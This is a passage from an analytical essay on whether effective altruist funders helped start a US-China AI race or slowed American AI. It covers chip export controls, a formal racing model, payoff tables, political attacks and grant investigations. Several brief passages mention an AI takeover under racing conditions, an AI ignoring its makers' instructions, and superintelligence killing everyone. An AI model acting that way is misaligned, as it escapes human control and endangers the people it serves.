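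Muehlhauser wanted to track the chips because a developer who could train a model on undeclared ones could ignore every other rule. Once officials know where the chips are, they can make a license depend on safety tests and notice when someone breaks the terms. Chips could also have security features that check whether their owner is complying or allow a remote shutdown. Most of these policies would also allow more time to solve the technical problems. Muehlhauser thought being able to slow AI down later, during the most dangerous period, mattered more than slowing it in 2023.

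Export controls on chips are among the options he purposely left off his list. He wrote in a footnote that the existing controls had "both pros and cons". They appealed to him because limits on selling chip-making equipment help preserve a unified supply chain. If China could make its own advanced chips, a system that worked by counting chips would miss many of them. He did propose controls on exporting the most capable models, but these would apply to buyers in any country.

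In the same footnote, Muehlhauser changes his mind about subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He had weakly favored them a year earlier, but now expected, without much confidence, that they would do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. The NSCAI and the congressional commission on China wanted much more public money for AI. Anyone who believed that the first country to build transformative AI would dominate the rest, and who wanted that country to be America, would seem to have little reason to disagree with them.

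However, Muehlhauser has since cited the controls on chips and chip-making equipment as an arguable example of concrete progress on the worst AI risks. He credits most such progress to dozens of people who worked for years, largely out of public view, and says that writings on AI risk had influenced many of them long before. Davis and Triolo allege something very similar, but Muehlhauser says the purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

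"Chips for Peace", a proposal in the national security publication Lawfare, develops this reasoning further. The US and its allies would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping nonmembers from undercutting the first two commitments, partly through export controls on AI hardware. The controls would protect countries that accept safety rules from a rival that gets ahead by ignoring them, so they make sense only if the members do accept the rules.

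### An early model of a race

The Oxford institute that critics describe as a source of the winner-take-all view also produced an early warning about racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to show how competing teams could end up taking almost no precautions. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh, later the lead author of the detailed case against the technology companies, for helpful discussions, and they cited a paper that Muehlhauser had co-written. Open Philanthropy's first listed grant to the institute dates from 2017, so the model can't be credited to its funding. But people on both sides of today's argument came from a very small group that worried about races before anyone in Washington did.

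In the model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins and its AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

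Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D. By going just below that level, the follower wins and gets about s − D, the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then receives 1 − e. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

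s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that takes more care than D/e gives the follower a reason to overtake it, so D/e is the most safety the leader can afford. If D is as large as e or larger, the leader can afford complete safety.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get almost 0.5 by undercutting it and only 0.3 by letting it win. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

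People who want America to stay far ahead can cite this result, because a longer lead leaves more room for caution. People who want better relations with China can cite it too, because lower enmity has the same effect. The enmity that matters is the follower's, so if the US leads, its safety depends on how badly Beijing would take an American victory. If chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also convinced Beijing that an American victory would be a disaster, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2.

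Armstrong and colleagues found that adding competitors raises the risk of disaster when the teams know one another's capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 and enmity is 1, their formulas give an average risk of 70% with two teams and 85% with five. They were surprised to find that this knowledge also raises the risk. With two teams, the risk is 55% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, but it has less reason to if it doesn't know.

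Armstrong and colleagues point out that their model gives all the teams the same enmity and has them settle immediately on a final level of safety, when real teams would react to one another over time. Nobody in the model can steal the leader's work, sign a treaty or punish a careless team. Safety always reduces speed at the same rate, although an AI that ignores its makers' instructions might not help them win. The model also assumes that any team can be perfectly safe if it goes slowly enough, which some AI researchers doubt.

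The most important simplification for this dispute is that the race ends when the first team finishes. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, and they cited arguments for that assumption but didn't defend it themselves. Their warning against racing, written years before the disputed policies, therefore starts from something close to the winner-take-all view.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave similar warnings without the mathematics. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, argued that if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could using the most straightforward methods, an AI takeover was more likely than not.

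### A longer lead, an agreement or a halt

People who accept that racing is dangerous still disagree about what to do. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, lists plans that include a Manhattan Project to beat China, a global project, tighter export controls and the removal of export controls. It criticizes supporters of these plans for sometimes talking past each other.

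Some want the US to get well ahead and then use part of its lead for safety work. Aschenbrenner, for example, argues that a two-year lead would allow six months of careful work, which follows the same logic as the model's D. The plan assumes that the leader will slow down once it is ahead. A government that has spent years and a great deal of money getting there may not want to, especially if it can't be sure how far behind its rival is.

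Others want an agreement with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for one by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma they use to represent the case for racing. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5, because the two countries could then work together on safety. A country that stays out while its rival races still gets 0.

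With these numbers, each country does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, holding back pays 5 and racing pays 3. If the rival races, racing pays 1 and holding back pays 0. So a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. That threshold shouldn't be taken literally, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. The payoffs also express their conclusions about risk and cooperation, so the table can't be evidence for those conclusions.

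They argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Even AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still help a small group seize power, or frighten a rival into a preventive war. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it finds them. They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. When they wrote in 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between leading labs and countries, and many top models had openly available weights.

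They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They also admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement on AGI, where a small violation could matter a great deal. A reader who distrusts Beijing could accept most of their paper and still want the US to race.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, a student of international relations objected to treating superintelligence as a national security matter at all costs. The student argued that governments decide what counts as a security threat, and that by treating all AI progress as one they can cause the arms race they fear. In the student's view, American commentators reacted to DeepSeek's model mainly because the company was Chinese, instead of using the occasion to build a norm against releasing very powerful models openly. The student added that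 the US lost in Afghanistan despite its far better technology, because countries fight most wars with limited aims and limited means. This is a fair answer to people who think that better AI wins every war, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who has in mind a lead large enough to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. The student agreed that technology is critical in total war, and did not oppose all export controls, which could in principle be combined with cooperation.

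People who want a halt think that both a longer lead and a limited agreement would fail. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, so there can be no winner. In the model's terms, s stays near zero however long the lead is. Muehlhauser has said that his own best guess since 2010 has been slightly milder: if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses most of their power over the future. He is less certain once he takes other people's opinions into account. His view is hard to reconcile with the charge that he paid people to promote a race that somebody wins, although a person who holds it might still think it better for cautious countries to be ahead.

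### Helen Toner on the race

Helen Toner helped found CSET, was its interim executive director when she spoke to Wiblin in September 2025, and had earlier served on OpenAI's board. She agreed that the US competes with China on AI, but distinguished this from a race, which has a finish line and leaves whoever crosses it second with nothing. People in some AI circles assume that the finish line is AI that can improve itself. She accepted that if those improvements compounded, whoever built such AI first might win for good. But she didn't think it at all clear that AI would develop like that, and she called treating it as an obvious winner-take-all race "a pretty risky proposition", because it makes certain tradeoffs look like obviously good ideas.

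She also criticized the policy that made CSET famous. She thought the good case was for controlling chip-making equipment, where China depends on a few foreign suppliers. Officials then shifted their attention to the chips themselves and carried out the equipment controls poorly. She said there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for. One of the few things people in Washington could agree on was "China bad", so a policy that hurt China could win support without anyone having to say how they would know if it was working.

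Her remarks are evidence against the view that CSET's staff brought a single clear doctrine into government, because if they had, officials would presumably have agreed on the goal. But she was speaking three years after the first controls, when CSET had reasons to distance itself from a widely criticized policy.

Toner also had doubts about an agreement with China. In 2015 China agreed to stop stealing American companies' trade secrets, but she said the general view is that the theft resumed within months. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the US sent some of its best technical experts, while China sent specialists in US relations who knew almost nothing about AI. The two sides had very little shared understanding of whether AGI was possible soon or dangerous. She also said the US was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models, which weakens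 the case for rushing ahead, since theft can quickly erase a lead.

### When a warning passes on the premise

Even if the foundation meant to reduce risk, it could have spread the winner-take-all view by funding people who argued from it. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, shows how this can happen. In its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the fund proposed strict export controls and devices to verify where chips are, as ways to "protect U.S. leadership and global stability". It took these ideas from *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose authors include Schmidt and Wang, both of whom appear in the case against the industry. The paper claims that a monopoly on superintelligence would bring an overwhelming advantage, but advises against seeking one. An official who remembers the claim and forgets the advice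 will come away with an argument for racing.

The CAIS Action Fund isn't one of the four grantees that critics mention most. The evidence on CSET, the most important of the four, supports a weaker claim, that it probably helped to spread the race narrative. Its early research included work on how skilled immigrants strengthen national security, and it wrote a lot about competing with China over chips. But Khan asked Congress to look for ways to cooperate with China, and Toner denies that anyone knows the contest to be winner-take-all. Critics would need a CSET paper that relied on the idea of permanent victory to show that Open Philanthropy's largest policy grant promoted the winner-take-all view. Davis and Triolo don't quote one.

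Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table suggests why warnings can have this effect. The advice to hold back depends on some trust in the rival, but the claim that the first AGI would be extremely powerful doesn't, so a reader who doesn't trust the rival can reject the advice and still accept the claim. This is only a possible mechanism, though. Officials could have heard the claim from AI companies or from Aschenbrenner's essay, and it would take their own testimony to know whether a funded warning persuaded them.

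The foundation can't use its intentions to dismiss the possibility that its grants made a race more likely. Under Muehlhauser's own arithmetic, a grant that did so counts as a loss even if it was meant to prevent a catastrophe. Because the foundation has no institutional view, critics can't treat a grantee's argument as the foundation's own, but the foundation also can't promise that its grantees, taken together, discouraged racing.

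Washington adopted only part of Muehlhauser's plan. The US restricted China's access to chips and chip-making equipment, but Congress never required American developers to get a license for their most powerful models. In his plan, the equipment controls were useful because they kept the supply chain concentrated, so that safety rules could bind everyone. Without those rules, the controls have the same effect as a policy meant only to help America win.

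## The opposite charge: that effective altruists are slowing America down

Davis and Triolo accuse effective altruists of helping to push the United States into a race with China. Since 2025 other critics, mostly technology investors, Trump officials and conservative journalists, have accused the same people of making America lose that race. They say Moskovitz and a few other donors pay nonprofits to exaggerate the dangers of AI, which frightens lawmakers into accepting rules that suit Anthropic. According to these critics, Chinese companies then catch up while American ones wait for permission.

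### David Sacks's case

Sacks made the charge famous while he was White House AI czar. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or getting a government to write rules that shield a company from competitors. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei disputed this and claimed common ground with Vance, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic.

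A few weeks later Sacks extended his criticism to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he argued on X that rich effective altruists had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and ranks Open Philanthropy first "by far".

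The total is believable, since published counts of Open Philanthropy's AI grants come to roughly $850 million by the end of 2025, though the counts don't all cover the same things. However, much of the money paid for technical research on how to control AI systems, which had nothing to do with public opinion.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed minds was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of grants from other differences that could explain the gap, such as the two countries' media and politics. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks that preoccupy the donors. That was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now because 63% of Americans in a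 Politico poll reported in September 2026 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Sacks's complaint was narrower by March 2026, when he said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which companies would need approval to release a model or to sell chips anywhere in the world. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media group, reports that he allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological but called the regime regulatory capture "regardless", because it would help big companies and keep new ones out.

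This version is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. It also has some support from Anthropic, which says governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company with tens of billions of dollars can afford to comply with such a system much more easily than a startup. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, Doescher (2026) adds that Anthropic can't afford for AI to stop being an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast.

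But the laws safety groups have won mostly exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety policies and report dangerous incidents. Rules that bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not their smaller rivals do little to protect the two companies. A licensing system could protect them, depending on how large a model had to be to need a license.

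### The September 2026 campaign

The Trump administration made the charge a theme of its messaging in September 2026, after several AI company leaders asked for slower development. The Defense Department posted a picture of Trump saluting with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the post as part of a wider campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. In a Fox News interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, blamed calls for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". According to Scribner, the administration argues that the safety worldview would put America at risk of falling behind China.

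An outside political adviser to Trump went further in a memo that circulated inside the White House that month, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser accuses the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo lists Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the effective altruist network.

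The Amodeis did not found effective altruism. MacAskill and Ord started the movement's first organizations. Although neither Amodei identifies as an effective altruist, both are close to the movement, since Dario once advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and Daniela is married to its co-founder.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains the choice of target politically. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left. Most were male, white, young and highly educated, which makes the group easy to caricature. Attacking it lets opponents of regulation discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. She adds that the administration feared a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had raised.

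Singer at first took the slogan for satire. He answered that GiveWell's donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities that it estimates will save over 340,000 lives. He also noted that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, warned in the 1950s that machines might get beyond human control. This is a fair defense of the movement's character, but it doesn't address whether its AI advocacy, including the licensing proposals, is good for the United States.

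### What the investigations found

Conservative news outlets have done most of the reporting behind this charge. Much of their account of who funded whom is accurate, but their conclusions about coordination are less well supported.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examines the Tarbell Center, which pays reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. It named Open Philanthropy as the center's largest donor and also listed the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors, both of which support work on AI risk. Tani's (2025) Semafor article, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, largely confirmed this. NBC added a disclosure to a story about OpenAI's legal threats against its critics after OpenAI complained that one of those critics helped fund the reporter's salary.

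Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at three host companies told Tani that their editors supervise the fellows. Tani still thought editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by a group with a point of view. The Examiner's own list of the fellows' subjects includes eating disorders, deepfakes, biased models and the energy use of data centers. Few of these stories concern human extinction, so the fellowships did little to spread fear of rogue AI, if that was the donors' aim.

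The Examiner also cites a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant to The Argument, an opinion outlet that later ran pieces critical of AI companies. The grant's stated purpose was journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth.

In September 2026 the paper tied the network to Anthropic, reporting in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) that the company's allies back organizations that warn about AI's harms. Moskovitz is both an early investor in Anthropic and a funder of such groups. But Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have taken up the cause to help the company.

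Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) has a better example of hidden origins. Humans First, which now presents itself as a grassroots conservative movement, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety that had early money from Open Philanthropy. In March its organizers included a veteran of a left-wing climate group. A month later the Trump ally Amy Kremer took over, and more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, then signed its letter asking Trump to examine and approve powerful models before release. Kremer says that the group had separated before she joined, that it has taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he hadn't given to the center for several years. A voter who thought the group had started independently would have been misled, though its origins don't show that Bannon's worries are insincere.

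The Examiner story also says that the movement has poured billions into shaping the AI debate, citing *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the America First advocacy group Bull Moose Project. That misuses the report's figure. The report counts $5.9 billion as already spent, but $3.9 billion of that is the total of Coefficient Giving's grants for all purposes. If about $850 million of those grants went to AI, some $3 billion went to malaria vaccines, farm animals and the foundation's other causes. The remaining $37.8 billion of the $43 billion is pledges, mostly by Anthropic's founders.

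The group's figures for election donations are more damaging. It says that Moskovitz gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, and that 99.8% of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. The network includes Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who give to Democrats for many reasons besides AI. The New York Post repeated the $611 million figure and described the money as going partly to AI safety organizations. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the Post's treatment deceptive. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology industry publication, reports that six grantmakers close to the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than $1 billion of this, and only about a third of its grants that year were for AI.

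The most ambitious claim comes from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face break-in, the July letter from AI company employees and an Anthropic researcher's resignation to win a government-mandated slowdown. The letter's own sponsors acknowledged support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang then traces both to effective altruism:

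- Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley arrived.
- Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and gave to a super PAC in the Public First network, which Wang says Anthropic primarily funds. Anthropic has probably given less than half of the parent group's money. Roots of Progress promotes technological progress, so it is an odd link in a plot to slow technology.
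- Encode's listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

So people with ties to the movement helped organize the letter, but it doesn't follow that they planned the crisis. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in themselves, and more than 1,300 people at competing companies chose to sign. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks among the top sources of campaign money for Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who each introduced an AI bill two days after the disclosure. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings reflect donations from employees or a company PAC. Obernolte is also a poor example of a captured politician, because safety groups had fought an earlier draft law he helped write.

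Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), from another conservative outlet, is insulting but raises a real question about whether the nonprofit evaluator METR is independent of Anthropic. Amodei proposed giving METR "employee-like access" to AI companies. METR grew out of a group led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's and an early member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These ties are a conflict of interest worth disclosing, although METR denies that they compromise it.

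### A worry that few people had to be paid to hold

Effective altruists are a small part of the group that now worries about AI. Altman, the Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk joined Amodei in asking for slower development. Altman's company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic, and OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to the super PAC that opposes Public First. Sacks could reply that every leading lab gains if rules keep newcomers out. That could explain the companies' position, but it doesn't explain why the public worries about AI, since the public gains nothing from an oligopoly.

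The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a Future of Life Institute official who lists Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders as supporters of one declaration on AI policy. These supporters don't all share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Safety groups also fund influencers' videos on AI risk, so Sacks is right that some of the alarm people see online is sponsored. Industry groups pay influencers too, but their campaigns in 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have made Americans like AI more.

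The history of earlier warnings is better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology, and others left OpenAI in 2024 with similar fears. Fortune (2026) argues that these warnings had less effect because there was no public backlash to join. By 2026, voters were already angry about data centers, so when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that September, his audience was ready to listen. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column in the conservative Blaze, notes that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. A publicist can help a story spread, but the effective altruist funders were already rich in 2023, and their money alone didn't produce a backlash then.

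Shared funders don't make people agree, either. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down", while Adelstein describes it to Roytburg as fragmented. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of letting early investors and staff believe that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI, and then pushing it. People all working for Anthropic's benefit would be unlikely to publish that accusation.

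Safety groups could answer some suspicions by being more open about their funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action for concealing its donors while attacking others for buying elections. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* notes that two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded the group, so its leadership is more bipartisan than Moskovitz's giving.

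### Leicht's complaint

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and wants more money for AI safety, agrees with the critics that too few organizations control it. In *The Flood*, he expects newly rich employees of AI companies to find only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington that can use their donations. Those groups have made the same two bets. They think time is on their side, so they block early compromises, and they have allied with labor unions, child safety groups and populists to protect state AI laws.

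His example is a nearly 300-page draft law from Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal ones and funded the government's AI testing center. In return, it would have overridden many state laws. Leicht liked the draft and admits this biases him. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that barely mentioned the safety provisions, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts the bill would have passed in any case. He worries that the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the coalition on something else will keep quiet.

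Sacks fears that the network will get the rules it wants, while Leicht fears that money coming through so few channels will provoke a backlash and kill reasonable compromises, leaving the country with no federal safety law. The episode fits Leicht's account better, because an operation built to win safety rules helped defeat a set of them.

### Would the rules help China?

The main reply on China is a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger close to effective altruism, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race and estimates what safety rules would cost. Two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, so he supposes the work might cost a large company $25 million. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of a training run, which he puts at $25 billion or more. People at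 AI labs told him that delay and paperwork would bring the figure nearer 1%, and he adds another 1% for the next round of rules. If America has ten times China's computing power, a 2% cost would reduce the ratio to about 9.8.

He then compares this with chip sales. IFP projects that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the safety rules would shorten it by three to six days, and the chip sales would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. Sacks opposed the rules and wanted looser limits on the chips.

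Alexander's estimate covers disclosure and testing, the main requests of safety groups in 2025. It doesn't cover a slowdown of the kind company leaders requested in September 2026, which would shorten the American lead by months unless China slowed too. He says most people who want a pause want one that binds both countries. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* also disputes his picture of China as a patient follower, arguing that Chinese labs innovate and that Beijing can redirect huge sums quickly if it decides AI matters more than it had thought. A smaller or shakier American lead would make each lost month more important. But the critic agrees that some opponents of safety rules argue in bad faith, such as those who claim America must sell China its best chips to beat it.

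### Starting a race and wanting to lose it

The two charges attribute contradictory motives to effective altruists. If effective altruists believed that the first country to build transformative AI wins forever, and wanted that country to be America, they would have no reason to hold American companies back. They would also have no reason to keep chips from China if they wanted America to lose.

One can test these motives against the policies that people close to the funders supported. The middle columns are simplified. For example, someone who wants America to win might accept licensing as a way to stop theft.

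| Policy | Wants only an American win | Wants AI slower everywhere | Wants America to lose | People close to the funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | For | For | Against | Matheny, Khan and Anthropic for; Muehlhauser saw pros and cons |
| License the most capable American models | Against | For | For | Muehlhauser, Matheny and Alstott for; Clark of Anthropic against in 2023 |
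| Subsidize American chip factories and AI research | For | Against | Against | Muehlhauser weakly against by 2023 |

Muehlhauser comes closest to wanting AI development to slow everywhere. Nobody in the last column fits the profile of someone who wants China to win. Anthropic doesn't fit any single motive, because it builds the most advanced models it can, campaigns for chip controls and asks for safety rules at home.

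A funder could consistently hold all three of Anthropic's positions, or want the US to be ahead and AI to develop more slowly. The reasoning is close to Aschenbrenner's, that a longer lead leaves time for safety work. Chip controls lengthen the lead, and licensing makes companies use some of that time to be cautious.

Both charges could also be true, whatever the funders intended. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people who most want to slow AI have so far only sped it up. Open Philanthropy, for example, could have sped up the race with its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and slowed American companies with later grants.

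Critics who make either charge object to chip controls. Triolo says that effective altruist ideas about compute governance helped to produce them. Sacks's "permissioning regime" includes approval for chip sales abroad, which the Framework for AI Diffusion required for many countries. In 2025 Nvidia attacked the GAIN AI Act, which would give American chip buyers priority, as the work of AI "doomers", although Banks, its Republican sponsor, called it an "America First" measure. Wilcox, writing after Anthropic's stock market listing, puts the company's support for export limits first among its offenses. Triolo and Sacks both want the controls loosened, Triolo because he thinks they provoke Beijing and make cooperation on safety impossible, and Sacks because he thinks they deprive American companies of customers and encourage China to make its own chips.

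Both sides use the Examiner's reporting as evidence. Its coverage of the Horizon fellowships, which found fellows working on chip controls for a Republican-led committee, was meant to expose effective altruist influence. Astral Codex Ten cites an Examiner article on effective altruists in Washington as proof that they were behind some of the strongest bills for keeping America ahead. Whether that influence helped or hurt the United States depends mostly on whether selling chips to China keeps China dependent on American technology or helps it catch up.

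## Did the money change the policy?

Both charges depend on the assumption that effective altruist money influenced federal policy. Four policies offer a test: the chip controls of October 2022, Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the Framework for AI Diffusion of January 2025, and the rise in military spending on AI. For each, the questions are whether a funded group helped make it and whether the officials who made it believed that the first country to build transformative AI would win permanently.

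The last column of the table grades the evidence that funders had influence. "Strong" means participants or documents describe what a funded group contributed. "Partial" means people from a funded group worked on the policy, but other causes could have produced much the same result. "Weak" means only that the government did something a funded group would have liked, or that the timing is consistent with influence.

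| Policy | Reasons officials gave | Winner-take-all argument | Funded groups involved | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip controls | Chinese weapons, military planning, surveillance | Not in the published reasons; hinted at in later private remarks | CSET, through former staff | Partial |
| October 2023 executive order | Safety, rights, workers, competition | None in its principles or its rules for AI models | RAND, through drafts | Strong, for one section |
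| Framework for AI Diffusion | Weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance, American leadership | Hinted at in private remarks | Former CSET staff, in roles nobody has described | Weak |
| Pentagon AI budget | Military competition with China | Mainly in contractors' arguments | None known | Weak |

The best evidence that the money influenced policy concerns the executive order, which has nothing to do with beating China. The Framework comes closest to assuming that the AI race will be decisive, but there is little evidence linking it to a funded group.

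### The October 2022 chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the controls on October 7, 2022. Sellers now needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau said it would normally refuse one. It also restricted chip-making equipment and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that the Bureau used two thresholds to decide which chips to cover, a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second matters because training a large AI model requires linking thousands of chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its best chips with the links slowed to 300 or 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the Bureau dropped the link-speed test and cut the processing threshold to 1,600.

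A rule designed this way is aimed at AI training, and some people noticed at the time. Later that month, Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the restrictions largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's published reasons were military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials wrote that China was using advanced computers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. They mentioned AI often, but as a tool for these purposes. They came closest to the race narrative when they mentioned that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but they didn't argue that whoever led would stay ahead.

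Reporting from the time supports the official version. In a New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, two dozen current and former officials and industry executives described intelligence reports that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to break the US government's strongest encryption. Officials debated for months how to respond. Sanctioning Russia after it invaded Ukraine had given them practice with powerful economic tools, and the war made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seem more likely. US officials tried to persuade the Dutch, Japanese and other governments to join in, then acted alone. Nobody in the article mentions AGI. Officials tend to give the most respectable motive for their own policy, but these accounts date from within days of the decision, before the idea of a race to AGI became popular in Washington.

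Triolo doubts the military reasons for the controls. He argues in The Cairo Review that the Chinese companies building the best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army, and that American officials misunderstood how China's civilian and military sectors work together. Even if he is right, the officials could have believed their reasons were sound.

CSET's influence came mainly through its former staff. According to Transformer's summary of WIRED's reporting, the key work on the controls traced back to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra. Documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House to help with AI policy, using the same 1970 personnel exchange law used to place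 Horizon fellows. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in the White House, though Open Philanthropy had funded CSET.

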